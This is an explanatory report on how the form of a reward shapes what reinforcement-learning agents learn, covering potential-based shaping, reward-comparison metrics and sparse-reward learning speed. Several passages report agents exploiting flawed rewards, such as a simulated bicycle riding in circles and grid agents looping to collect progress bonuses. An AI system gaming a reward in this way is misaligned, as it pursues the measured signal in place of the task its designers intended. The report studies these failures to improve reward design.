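# How the form of a reward or goal changes what a reinforcement-learning agent learns

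## What are the parts of a reinforcement-learning problem, and in what forms can a goal be written?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program learns by trial and error how to act. The program is called the agent, and whatever it acts on is called its environment. After each action the agent receives a number, called the reward, and training makes it more likely to choose actions that lead to a higher total reward. Researchers use the method for tasks such as playing board games, making robots walk and controlling industrial processes.

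The designer also uses the reward to specify the goal, and the same goal can be written as many different rewards. A designer who wants a robot to leave a maze can reward it for escaping, penalize it for every step it spends inside, or give it a reward based on its distance from the exit. The robot may learn faster with one of these rewards than with another, and it may end up doing something the designer didn't intend.

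### States, actions, rewards and returns

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a standard reference in the field, describe it as three signals passing between agent and environment. At each time step the agent receives a state, which describes its current situation, and chooses an action. One step later it receives a reward and the next state. The state must include everything about the past that affects the future, a condition called the Markov property. The agent's rule for choosing actions is called a policy, and it gives the probability of each action in each state. Many tasks are divided into episodes, such as single games or trips through a maze, each of which ends in a terminal state before the next one starts afresh.

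We illustrate these terms with a corridor, which is the example used throughout. It has six cells in a row, numbered 0 to 5. The agent starts in cell 0 and the goal is cell 5. On each step the agent moves one cell left, moves one cell right, or stays, and a move into an end wall leaves it where it is. The reward depends on the cell the agent enters, and staying in a cell counts as entering it again. The state is the agent's cell number, and "always move right" is a policy.

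What training tries to raise is the return, the sum of rewards over an episode. Usually the sum gives less weight to later rewards, by means of a discount factor between 0 and 1. With the corridor's discount factor of 0.9, the return is

G = r₁ + 0.9 r₂ + 0.9² r₃ + 0.9³ r₄ + …

where r₁ is the reward after the first move. The first reward counts in full, as in Sutton and Barto's definition. If the corridor pays 1 for reaching cell 5 and the agent walks straight there, the 1 arrives on the fifth move and the return is 0.9⁴, or about 0.656. An agent that wastes two moves on the way gets 0.9⁶, about 0.531.

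Murphy (2024), in the overview *Reinforcement Learning*, gives two reasons to use a discount factor. It keeps the return finite when the interaction never ends, and it favours reaching a goal sooner. One can also read the factor as the chance that the interaction continues at each step, so a factor of 0.9 corresponds to a one-in-ten chance of stopping. With a factor of 0, only the next reward counts, so an agent in cell 4 has a reason to move right and an agent in cell 2 has none. With a factor of 1, reaching the goal in five moves is worth the same as reaching it in five hundred. Sutton and Barto set an exercise on this point, in which a robot gets 1 for escaping a maze and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. The robot shows no improvement, and they ask whether the designer has communicated the task to it.

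An optimal policy has an expected return from every state that is at least as high as any other policy's. There may be several optimal policies. To find one, the agent tries actions, observes the rewards that follow, and becomes more likely to take the actions that led to higher returns. Many algorithms do this by estimating the expected return after each action and correcting the estimates after every step. The agent also has to try actions that currently look worse, because it cannot learn from a reward it has never received.

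Sutton and Barto propose in their "reward hypothesis" that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be captured as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. Murphy comments that whether this is true depends on what one means by "goals and purposes". For a designer, the practical difficulty is choosing that signal.

### The task metric, the training reward and the goal as an input

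People use the word "goal" for at least three parts of a reinforcement-learning system.

The task metric is the measure of success the designer cares about. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a function that scores a whole trajectory, the full sequence of states and actions in an episode. In the corridor, it might be whether the agent reaches cell 5 within ten moves. The training reward is the number the agent receives after each step. The two can be the same, but a metric that records only success or failure is often hard to learn from, so designers train the agent on a more informative reward instead. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function.

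Sutton and Barto advise against putting such guidance into the reward, which they think should convey what the designer wants done and leave the agent to find out how. In their example, a chess program rewarded for taking pieces might learn to take them even when doing so loses the game. They suggest putting hints about method elsewhere, such as in the agent's initial policy. The advice is good, but few people follow it. Booth and colleagues note that Sutton and Barto's own textbook departs from it by adding an exploration bonus to one agent's reward.

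In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the goal is also an input to the policy, which receives a description of it along with the state. The survey *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) defines such a goal by three components: a vector that the policy can take as input, a reward function for that goal, and a continuation function that sets the timescale for achieving it. In the corridor, the designer could pick a random target cell for each episode, show its number to the agent, and give a reward of 1 when the agent's cell matches the number. The agent would then learn one policy for six targets. The number is the goal input, the 1 is the training reward, and the share of targets the agent reaches in time could be the task metric.

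### Four rewards for one corridor

This report will return to four ways of writing the goal "get to cell 5". In the formulas, s′ is the cell the agent enters. The last column gives the return for an agent that walks straight to cell 5 and, if the episode continues, stays there.

| Reward form | Reward for entering cell s′ | On reaching cell 5 | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 1 if s′ = 5, otherwise 0 | Episode ends | 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656 |
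| Every step at the goal | 1 if s′ = 5, otherwise 0 | Episode continues | 0.9⁴ + 0.9⁵ + … ≈ 6.561 |
| One-shot | 1 if s′ = 5 for the first time in the episode, otherwise 0 | Episode continues | 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656 |
| Distance-based | −(5 − s′) | Episode continues | −4 − 2.7 − 1.62 − 0.729 ≈ −9.049 |

The arrival reward and the reward for every step at the goal have the same formula. They differ only in whether the episode ends when the agent reaches the goal, yet one return is ten times the other. The rule for ending an episode is therefore part of how the designer writes the goal, although it is not in the reward function.

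The one-shot reward violates the Markov property when the state is only the cell number, because entering cell 5 gives a reward of 1 the first time and 0 the second time. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2011) describes the standard fix, which is to add one bit to the state that records whether the agent has already achieved the goal. Standard algorithms then work again. Rewards that depend on more complicated histories need more memory. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), an agent must find gold or platinum and carry it to a market, where it receives 1 for gold and 1.1 for platinum. A small state machine running beside the environment tracks what the agent has found.

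A common variant of the arrival reward gives a constant penalty at each step until the agent succeeds. *First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL* (2025) lists these two forms as the typical ways to model a task of reaching a goal. In the corridor, the penalty version gives −1 for entering any of cells 0 to 4 and 0 for entering cell 5, and the direct walk has a return of −3.439. Sutton and Barto describe a similar choice for a cart that has to keep a pole upright. The reward can be +1 for every step without a fall, or it can be −1 at each fall and 0 otherwise, with discounting in the second case. Under both, the agent does best by keeping the pole up for as long as possible.

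The names for these forms overlap because they describe different properties. "Sparse" and "dense" describe how often the reward carries information. A sparse reward is zero or constant almost everywhere and changes only on success, while a dense reward gives the agent information about its progress on most steps. "Distance-based" describes what the designer computes the reward from, and "one-shot" describes how many times the agent can be rewarded for an event. A distance-based reward is one kind of dense reward, and a reward for a walking robot's forward motion at each step is another. The Farama Foundation's widely used library of simulated robot tasks includes an arm-reaching task with both sparse and dense versions. The sparse reward changes only when the tip of the arm comes within 5 centimetres of the target, and the dense reward is the negative of the distance between them.

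One-shot rewards are usually sparse, but they don't have to be. A designer could give a small reward for the first visit to each cell of the corridor, and an agent walking right would then get a reward on every move.

In *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025) measure sparsity by reward density, the share of possible transitions whose reward exceeds the base reward, which is typically zero. With the arrival reward, the corridor has 15 transitions (three actions in each of cells 0 to 4) and one is rewarded, so the density is 1/15. The one-shot reward is sparser because its extra bit adds 18 transitions after the first arrival, none of them rewarded, which lowers the density to 1/33. When the agent earns 1 for every step at the goal, 3 of 18 transitions are rewarded. Reward density does not measure difficulty. When Molinghen and Lenaerts removed unrewarded transitions from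 a small maze, the density rose, but random exploration found the exit less often.

"Sparse" also has two meanings that are easy to confuse. Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, call a reward spatially sparse when few actions yield a high reward, and temporally sparse when the reward comes only after a sequence of actions. A task can have one kind of sparsity without the other. The arrival reward in the corridor has both, since only one transition is rewarded and the agent needs at least five moves to reach the goal.

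A designer can also add shaping rewards, which guide learning towards a goal that another reward already defines. When several agents work together, the designer can give them all one shared reward or compute a separate reward for each.

### What a change of reward can alter

Replacing one reward with another may change which policy is optimal, which policy the agent finds in practice, and what the agent does in situations outside its training.

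Whether a policy is optimal depends on the reward, the discount factor and the environment, not on the learning algorithm. Walking straight from cell 0 to cell 5 is optimal under all four corridor rewards, but they differ in what is optimal after arrival. The distance-based reward and the reward for every step at the goal both make it optimal to stay in cell 5. The one-shot reward gives no further reward after arrival, so wandering back to cell 0 is just as good as staying.

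Even specialists often write reward functions that fail to encode the intended task. Booth and colleagues asked 30 experts to train an agent in a small grid world containing food and water. The task metric was the number of steps on which the agent was not hungry, and the agent could eat only when it was not thirsty. In 53% of cases, the expert's reward function failed to encode the task. For example, if the reward for being hungry but not thirsty is at least as high as the reward for being fed, the optimal policy is to go to the water and keep drinking. Booth and colleagues attribute part of the problem to how the experts tended to judge each state and action by itself, whereas the algorithm adds up rewards over time.

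The policy an agent finds in practice also depends on the algorithm, its settings and the length of training. An agent that moves at random in the corridor has a 1 in 243 chance of going right five times in a row. Until it first reaches cell 5, the arrival reward is always zero, so the agent has no reason to prefer one move to another. Under the distance-based reward, its first step to the right gives a reward of −4, while staying gives −5.

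That difference can be only in how fast the agent learns. In *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent learned to turn a crystal to a target orientation. The sparse reward was −1 per step and +100 at the target, and the dense reward also depended on the direction and size of each rotation. Over five training runs for each reward, the agent learned more slowly from the sparse one but reached the same performance by the end. In other cases, the result depends on which algorithm is used with the reward. Booth and colleagues found that 68% of the experts they studied had overfitted the reward, meaning that it worked well with the algorithm or settings the expert had chosen and worse with others. An agent may therefore perform poorly even when the reward's optimal policy is the right one.

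Neither the optimal return in training nor the return an agent achieves there determines how it will behave in new situations. Suppose one agent is rewarded for arriving at cell 5 and another for every step it spends there. Both learn to walk straight to the cell, so their training records on the way there would look identical. Both are then run in a corridor where the episode never ends. The agent with the every-step reward has practised staying in cell 5. The other has never had to choose an action there, because its training episodes always stopped on arrival, so what it does next depends on how its policy generalises from the cells where it has acted.

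Murphy distinguishes generalising across the states of one environment from generalising across environments, as when a video game generates a new level for every episode. A goal-conditioned agent may also face unfamiliar goals. *Dual Goal Representations* (2025) reports that a goal representation learned from the time needed to travel between states improved both performance and generalisation in simulated robot tasks. The method changed the agent's input, so the result is evidence about how to describe a goal to an agent and only indirectly about how to reward one.

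## When do two different rewards ask for the same behaviour?

Two reward functions can give very different numbers and still have the same optimal policies. A designer who knows which changes preserve the optimal policies can add guidance to a reward without altering the goal. Two kinds of change preserve them in every environment: multiplying all the rewards by a positive number, and adding a bonus of a form called potential-based shaping.

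In the simple case, the two rewards differ only in scale. If every reward becomes ten times larger, so does every return, so the same policy still has the highest return.

Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which policy is best in a task that never ends, because every policy gains the same amount. It can when the agent is able to end the episode. For example, with the corridor's arrival reward, the episode ends at cell 5. If we add 1 to the reward for every step, walking straight to cell 5 has a return of about 4.75. An agent that never arrives does better, with a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

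### Why potential-based shaping leaves the optimum alone

A potential, usually written Φ, is a score that the designer gives to each state, normally higher for states that seem closer to the goal. The shaping reward for a step from state s to state s′ is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that adding F to a reward preserves the optimal policy.

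The proof consists of adding up F over an episode. Call the states the agent passes through s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, up to s_T. The discounted sum of the shaping rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second takes it away again. The same happens to Φ(s₂), Φ(s₃) and every other potential along the way, which leaves

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

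The start term, −Φ(s₀), is the same for every policy because the agent doesn't choose where it starts. The end term shrinks to zero in a task that never ends, and the designer can set it to zero in a task that does. The shaping then adds the same amount to every policy's return, so it cannot change which policy is best.

If the potential in the corridor is minus the distance to the goal, it rises from −5 in cell 0 to 0 in cell 5. An agent that walks straight to the goal gets shaping rewards of 1.4, 1.3, 1.2, 1.1 and 1, which have a discounted sum of 5. An agent that stays in cell 0 forever gets 0.5 on every step, which also has a discounted sum of 5. The arrival reward raises the return for walking straight to 5.656, while the return for never arriving stays at 5. The gap of 0.656 is the same as without shaping.

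A second proof compares actions instead of whole episodes. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, start from the best return the agent can expect after taking a given action in a given state. Shaping lowers this value by Φ(s) for every action available in state s, so the best action stays the same. It also lowers the value of any policy in state s by Φ(s), so a policy that is nearly optimal under the shaped reward is nearly optimal under the original one, by the same margin.

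Even an inaccurate potential preserves the ordering of policies. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) therefore uses a model that interprets images to supply the potential. The potential may also change during training, but then the formula must use the old potential for the state the agent leaves and the new one for the state it enters (Bahrpeyma, 2026, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*).

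The corridor's arrival reward is also equivalent to its step-penalty version, because scaling and shaping together convert one into the other. The conversion multiplies the arrival reward by 10 and adds shaping with a potential of 10 in cells 0 to 4 and 0 in cell 5. A move that doesn't reach cell 5 then gives 0 + 9 − 10 = −1, and the move into cell 5 gives 10 + 0 − 10 = 0.

### Conditions that designers forget

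The end term causes the most problems. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) points out that it depends on the agent's actions, since they influence which state the agent finishes in. Suppose the designer lowers all the corridor's potentials by 5, so that cell 4 has −6 and cell 5 has −5. From cell 4, finishing gives 0.9 × (−5) + 6 = 1.5 in shaping and 1 for arrival, or 2.5 in total. Staying in cell 4 forever gives 0.6 per step, which adds up to 6 after discounting, so the agent does better by never finishing.

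The standard fix is to set the potential of every terminal state to zero. Finishing from cell 4 is then worth 7, and staying is still worth 6. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) credits this fix to Grześ (2017), but leaves it out of one stage of its own method so that shaping has a stronger effect on learning speed. This biases the optimum in that stage, and the full procedure corrects the bias afterwards.

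An episode that stops because time has run out needs different treatment, since the agent hasn't reached a terminal state. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) keep the ordinary potential there. With their discount factor of 0.99 and limit of 324 steps, the term this leaves in the return is at most about 4% of the largest potential.

The discount factor in the shaping formula must also match the one in the return. Suppose the corridor's potential is the cell number, and 0 at the end of the episode. From cell 4, finishing gives a return of −4 + 1 = −3, while staying for ever gives −0.4 per step, for a discounted return of −4. If the designer leaves out the discount factor and uses Φ(s′) − Φ(s), finishing still gives −3 but staying gives 0, so the agent's best policy is to stay next to the goal for ever.

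In an endless task, the potential must also be bounded, or the end term might not go to zero. In a task without discounting, Klassen's version of the proof assumes that every policy eventually reaches a final state, where the potential is zero.

### What goes wrong when stepping back is free

To help an agent reach a goal, a designer might give it a bonus of 1 for each step towards the goal. If there is no penalty for stepping away, the agent can collect the same bonus repeatedly by moving back and forth.

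Consider an agent in cell 4 of the corridor, with the arrival reward in place. If it finishes, it gets 1 for the step and 1 for arriving, which makes 2. It could instead step back to cell 3, return to cell 4, and repeat this for ever. Each step back gives 0 and each step forward gives 1, so the return is

0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + … = 0.9 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 4.74.

Going back and forth is worth more than twice as much as reaching the goal.

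Potential-based shaping removes the incentive to loop by penalising the step back. If the potential is minus the distance, stepping back from cell 4 gives −0.8 and stepping forward again gives 1.1. One round trip has a discounted return of −0.8 + 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.19, and repeating it forever gives 0.19 / (1 − 0.81) = 1.

| Reward, starting in cell 4 | Finish at once | Step back and forth for ever |
|---|---|---|
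| Arrival reward only | 1 | 0 |
| With a bonus of 1 for each step forward | 2 | 4.74 |
| With potential-based shaping | 2 | 1 |

The round trip still has a small positive value, but this does no harm. An agent starting from cell 4 gets a total shaping reward of 1 whatever it does, and it also gets the arrival reward if it finishes.

The best-known historical case comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, in which Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. Their first reward function gave a bonus for progress towards the goal and had no penalty for moving in the opposite direction. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Klassen's slides quote their explanation: "Such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function". The agent earned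 a reward on the part of each circle where it was heading towards the goal, and received no punishment on the rest. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* gives a similar example, in which a football-playing agent rewarded for touching the ball might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested the same mistake under controlled conditions. Their agent saw only nearby squares and had to cross a 9 × 9 grid through the single opening in a line of wall or lava. They gave 20 agents a bonus whenever the straight-line distance to the goal fell, with no penalty when it rose. None of these agents learned the task, and nearly every test episode contained a loop. Other agents received the same distance information through potential-based shaping. By the end of training, they reached the goal in 97% of test episodes with the wall and 61% with the lava. Both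 groups used the same distance measure and learning algorithm, so the difference in results comes from the form of the bonus.

### The converse, and how much it proves

Ng and colleagues also proved that, conversely, any added reward other than potential-based shaping may lead to suboptimal policies unless the designer knows more about the environment. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) states more exactly that, for any such addition, there is some original reward and some environment in which the old and new rewards have no optimal policy in common.

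Other bonuses can still be harmless in a particular task. If the corridor's forward bonus is 0.1 instead of 1, still with no penalty for stepping back, finishing from cell 4 is worth 1.1 and looping only 0.47, so the optimal policy is the intended one. But this depends on the discount factor as well as the size of the bonus. With a discount factor of 0.99, the same bonus makes looping worth about 4.97, more than finishing.

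A designer who knows the environment can change the reward in more ways without changing which policies are optimal. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) works out the full set of these changes for a given task, which includes more than scaling and shaping. For example, if an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, a reward of 1 in both states has the same expected value as a reward of 2 in one and 0 in the other, so the two rewards are interchangeable as long as the probabilities stay equal.

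Two rewards can therefore make the same behaviour optimal in one environment without being equivalent. In the corridor, the raw distance reward and the reward for every step at the goal both make it optimal to walk to cell 5 and stay there. They differ if the agent must instead choose between staying in cell 3 for ever and tossing a coin to decide whether it stays for ever in cell 5 or cell 0. Under the distance reward, cell 3 is better, at −2 per step against an average of −2.5 for the coin toss. Under the every-step reward, the coin toss is better, at an average of 0.5 per step against 0 for cell 3.

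Many rewards in current use have no guarantee of this kind. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) studies rewards written by language models and notes that they don't follow the potential-based form. Bonuses repeated at every step can favour longer episodes. A bonus that the agent can collect only once avoids the endless loop, but it can still change which route is best. For example, if an agent starts in cell 2 of the corridor and can collect a single bonus of 1 for visiting cell 0, it does better by going there first.

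### Comparing rewards without training an agent

It is often hard to tell whether two reward functions are equivalent, especially when one is a neural network trained on human judgements. Gleave and colleagues describe two ways that training an agent on each and comparing what they do can mislead. The training may fail even though the reward is right, or the reward may be wrong in a way the test environment doesn't reveal. For example, suppose a user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent will correctly go to A until A becomes unreachable, and then it will go to C, the user's last choice.

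They propose measuring the distance between the reward functions directly, with a method called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It has two steps. The first converts each reward into a standard form that removes any potential-based shaping:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here E is an average over states S and S′ and actions A drawn at random. Suppose a designer raises the potential of state s by 1. The reward for leaving s falls by 1, and so does the average reward for leaving s. The formula subtracts that average, so the two changes cancel. The term for s′ cancels in the same way, and the last term removes constants.

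The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a sample of transitions and converts it to a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). Positive scaling doesn't change the correlation, so equivalent rewards have a distance of 0. The largest possible distance is 1.

Gleave and colleagues first tried EPIC on a 3 × 3 grid. A sparse reward and a dense one had an EPIC distance of 0, even though they looked very different. Two other rewards, called Path and Cliff, had the same optimal policy when every move succeeded, but their EPIC distance was 0.27. The difference matters when the agent can slip, because the best policy for Cliff then takes a detour with a penalty of 1 to avoid the direct route, which runs beside squares with a penalty of 4.

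They then tested rewards that algorithms had learned from data, in a simulated maze where a point has to get around a wall. Two of the learned rewards were close to the true one, at EPIC distances of 0.036 and 0.069. Agents trained on them did about as well as agents trained on the true reward, even in a second maze with the wall in a different place. Agents trained on two others, at distances of 0.57 and 0.78, did much worse in both mazes. The EPIC distances, computed using only the first maze, predicted how well the agents did in both.

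The EPIC distance between two rewards depends on which transitions are in the sample. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage, which was identical to the true reward except for a larger reward near one false goal. Random movement and an expert policy both rarely visited that area, and EPIC put Mirage at a distance of 0.017 from the true reward using transitions from the first and 0.00005 using transitions from the second. A mixture of the two policies visited the area more often, and the distance rose to 0.397. The small distances were misleading, because agents trained on Mirage performed very badly.

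Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance limits how much return an agent can lose by optimising the wrong reward, provided the sample covers the relevant transitions. However, their limit depends on the size of the rewards. *STARC* (2023) proves that no measure of EPIC's type is "sound", meaning that a small distance guarantees a small loss compared with the range of returns the environment allows. If all policies have similar returns, a loss that is small compared with the rewards can still be most of the difference between the best and worst policies.

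Another difficulty is that EPIC's averages include jumps between states that the agent could never make. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) observes that a learned reward may give meaningless values for such jumps, and proposes a measure called DARD that stays closer to possible transitions. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) give the example of a 10 × 10 grid, which has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions between states. An agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. They call this shortage of data transition sparsity, which is unrelated to sparse rewards.

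Their own measure, SRRD, adds further terms to the standard form so that shaping cancels better when many transitions are missing. They tested it on 20 × 20 versions of two simulated tasks, a grid world and a ball avoiding moving obstacles. In each trial they sampled data from a reward and from a shaped copy of it, so the correct distance was 0. SRRD came closer to 0 than EPIC or DARD when data were scarce. When the agent could move only to neighbouring squares, EPIC did hardly better than a plain correlation that doesn't remove shaping.

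Nyanhongo and colleagues also used the measures to identify which agent had produced recorded behaviour, by comparing rewards computed from the recordings. The data came from seven domains, including the video game StarCraft II, robot manipulation and hospital records. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of 28 combinations of domain and reward type, and than DARD in 24. The margins were often small. With hand-written rewards, SRRD was right 76.5% of the time in StarCraft II, against 67.4% for EPIC, but only 59.2% of the time in the hospital data, against 56.5% for EPIC. SRRD's advantage was largest where the researchers had added potential-based shaping themselves, the only kind of distortion it is designed to remove.

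### What equal optima leave open

The shaping theorem is about optimal policies, and a trained agent may not have learned one. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proved that shaping has the same effect on certain learning algorithms as changing their initial estimates of how good each action is. Shaping can therefore speed up learning or slow it down, depending on how good those estimates are, even though the optimal policy stays the same.

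Equivalent rewards can also lead to different learned policies. In one of Khabibullaev and Dandekar's tests, agents with a narrow view had to get past a wall. All 10 agents with the plain sparse reward learned to do it. Of the 10 that also had shaping based on the shortest path to the goal, 3 got stuck in loops and never learned. The researchers suspected that the small positive reward this shaping gives for standing still caused the failures, so they shifted the potential to turn that reward into a penalty. Two of 10 agents still failed, and the cause remains unknown.

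Their lava task shows that shaping can mislead an agent during learning even when it leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged. Because the potential is zero in every terminal state, an agent halfway to the goal got a shaping reward of about 0.5 for stepping into lava, and at most 0.12 for a step towards the goal. Over a whole episode, the shaping adds up to the same amount whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so dying is never optimal. Early in training, however, agents with straight-line shaping died in 53% of episodes, compared with 23% for agents without shaping.

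The theorem extends to new environments, but only for optimal policies. Two equivalent rewards still have the same optimal policies after the walls move, but an agent that has already been trained still follows the policy it learned before the change. In Gleave and colleagues' maze experiment, the good learned rewards still worked after the wall moved because the researchers trained new agents on them. Policies trained in the first maze ran into the wall in the second.

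## Why do agents learn slowly from sparse rewards, and when do dense rewards help?

Two reward functions can have the same optimal policy but require very different amounts of training. Agents usually learn more slowly from a sparse reward because they have to succeed by chance before they have anything to learn from. A dense reward can remove this wait, but some dense rewards are harder to learn from than a sparse one.

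### Waiting for the first success

With the corridor's arrival reward, an agent that moves at random takes 45 moves on average to first reach cell 5. If the goal were 20 cells away, it would take 630, which is still manageable. The wait grows much faster with distance when a mistake undoes earlier progress. If every move to the left sent the agent back to cell 0, the average would be 93 moves for a goal 5 cells away and about 3.1 million for a goal 20 cells away.

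The agent must reach the goal several times before it learns the whole route. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, estimates the return for each action and corrects each estimate using the reward and the best estimate in the next state. If all the estimates start at zero, the first arrival at cell 5 changes only the estimate for moving right from cell 4. An agent that walks straight to the goal every time needs five successes before the reward affects its estimates in cell 0.

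In *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search*, Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2026) separated these two delays. Their agent had to find a goal 40 steps away on a 120 × 120 grid, with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. At random moments during training, they moved the agent back to the start without erasing what it had learned. They did the same to a random walker that never learned. The resets sped up the agent's learning by more than they sped up the walker's search, so finding the goal sooner couldn't fully explain the faster learning. Resets also cut off long, wandering attempts, so the successful ones were shorter, and each carried the value of the goal further back towards the start.

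### Why a penalty for each step can help

A constant penalty until the agent succeeds makes its search more systematic. Suppose the corridor agent has the step-penalty reward and all its estimates start at zero. It moves left in cell 0 and gets −1. That move now looks worse than the two it hasn't tried, so it tries one of them next. With the arrival reward, all three estimates stay at zero and the agent keeps choosing at random.

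Koenig and Simmons analysed this effect in 1993. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, 2022) summarises the result for Q-learning with estimates that start at zero. Learning time can grow exponentially with the number of states if the agent is rewarded only at the goal, but with a penalty for each step it grows no faster than the number of actions times the square of the number of states.

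These two rewards are equivalent up to scaling and shaping, so the difference comes entirely from the learning process and depends on the initial estimates. If every estimate in the corridor started at −10, a penalty would leave them unchanged, because −1 + 0.9 × (−10) = −10, and the agent would again choose at random.

Zhou and colleagues used both rewards in MountainCar, a standard test in which a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. Each agent was a neural network trained with a form of Q-learning. They used the usual valley and one with a deeper trap on the left, and ran 2,048 agents at each reset rate. They used resets to test whether the agents were struggling to find the goal.

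| Valley | Reward of 1 only at the goal | Penalty of 1 per step |
|---|---|---|
| Deep | Moderate resets sped up learning | Little effect, and slight harm from frequent resets |
| Usual | No benefit from resets | No benefit from resets |

Finding the goal was therefore the main obstacle only with the goal reward in the deep valley. In the usual valley, the agents found the goal reliably without help. The experiment doesn't measure how much faster agents learn with one reward than the other, because Zhou and colleagues tuned the learning settings separately for each, using a learning rate 40 times higher with the step penalty.

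### Few rewarded actions or a late reward

Vastola and Rajan built a mathematical model to find out whether spatial sparsity (few rewarded actions) or temporal sparsity (a late reward) slows learning more.

Their agent pursues a target in a space with D dimensions. At the start of each episode, it observes some information about the target, such as its velocity. It then chooses a velocity for each of M time steps, and these velocities determine its endpoint. The return consists of a penalty for high speeds and a bell-shaped bonus, which is highest when the endpoint is on the target and almost zero far away. A narrower bell makes the reward spatially sparser. The reward is also temporally sparse, because the bonus depends only on the endpoint.

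The agent learns with REINFORCE, an algorithm that adds random variation to the actions and shifts the average action towards the variations that led to higher returns. In the simplest version of the task, the target's endpoint is always the same. Call it b*, and call the agent's average endpoint b. If the speed penalty is negligible and the random variation is equal in all directions, b changes at the rate

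db/dτ = η g β (b* − b) p(b)

p(b) = (β/2π)^(D/2) × e^(−β|b − b*|²/2)

Here τ is training time, η is the learning rate and g is the size of the bonus. The effective width of the target is 1/√β, which is larger when the bell is wider or the agent's actions vary more. The term (b* − b) gives the direction and distance to the target. Vastola and Rajan call p(b) the hitting probability because it reflects how often the agent's attempts land close enough to earn the bonus.

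As the agent gets further from the target, p(b) shrinks much faster than the distance grows. The distance in target widths, multiplied by the exponential term, is 0.61 at one width, 0.0013 at four widths and about 0.00000009 at six, so an agent far from the target learns very slowly.

Solving the equation for an agent that starts far away gives the learning time

t ≈ (1/(ηgβ)) × (2π/β)^(D/2) × e^(E/2)/E

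where E is the square of the starting distance, measured in target widths. An agent that starts six widths away needs roughly 9,000 times as long as one that starts four widths away. The time also grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If the agent starts with the same error in every direction, E is proportional to D, so each extra dimension increases the exponent.

The number of time steps, M, doesn't appear in the formula. The bonus depends only on the endpoint, so learning moves the average velocities at all steps towards the target simultaneously. When Vastola and Rajan increased the number of steps in simulations with 500 random starts, learning time stayed about the same.

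Temporal sparsity adds a second phase of learning. The agent first learns to reach the target by an inefficient path, then straightens the path to reduce the speed penalty. This refinement is slower than the final approach to the target, but the remaining error still shrinks exponentially.

The model also suggests that the agent can avoid the exponential wait by varying its actions more when it is far from the target and less as it gets closer, so that its attempts keep earning some of the bonus. Learning time then grows with the cube of the starting distance. It still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, but is shorter by orders of magnitude.

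A similar effect can occur without deliberate adjustment. An agent can learn faster when the target's position varies widely between episodes, even though it has more to learn. Its response to information about the target temporarily becomes less accurate, so its endpoints spread more widely and some land near the target.

### How far the model applies

Some of the model's assumptions make temporal sparsity look less harmful than it often is. When an agent takes a hundred actions and receives one reward at the end, a single episode gives it little information about which actions helped. This credit assignment problem makes the correction to each action noisy. Vastola and Rajan assume a very large number of episodes and very small corrections, so the noise averages out. They also increase the learning rate in proportion to the number of steps. Their result therefore shows that a late reward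 still moves the agent in the right direction on average, but the agent may still need more episodes when its task has more steps.

The model is also "open-loop", meaning that the agent chooses all its velocities before it moves and can't correct them later. Its average velocities depend linearly on what it observes, and each time step has its own parameters. A neural network playing a game, by contrast, uses the same parameters at every step, and its early moves change the situations it faces later. Vastola and Rajan present the model as one whose equations they can solve, and don't claim that it explains reward sparsity in every environment.

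An older experiment shows that delaying a reward can be enough to make training fail. Lim, Novoseller and colleagues (2022), in *Policy-Based Bayesian Experimental Design for Non-Differentiable Implicit Models*, trained an agent to choose measurements. In one task, the agent had ten noisy measurements to locate two hidden sources whose signal weakened with distance. The agent received the sparse reward, an estimate of the total information gained, only after the last measurement. The dense reward was the increase in that estimate after each measurement.

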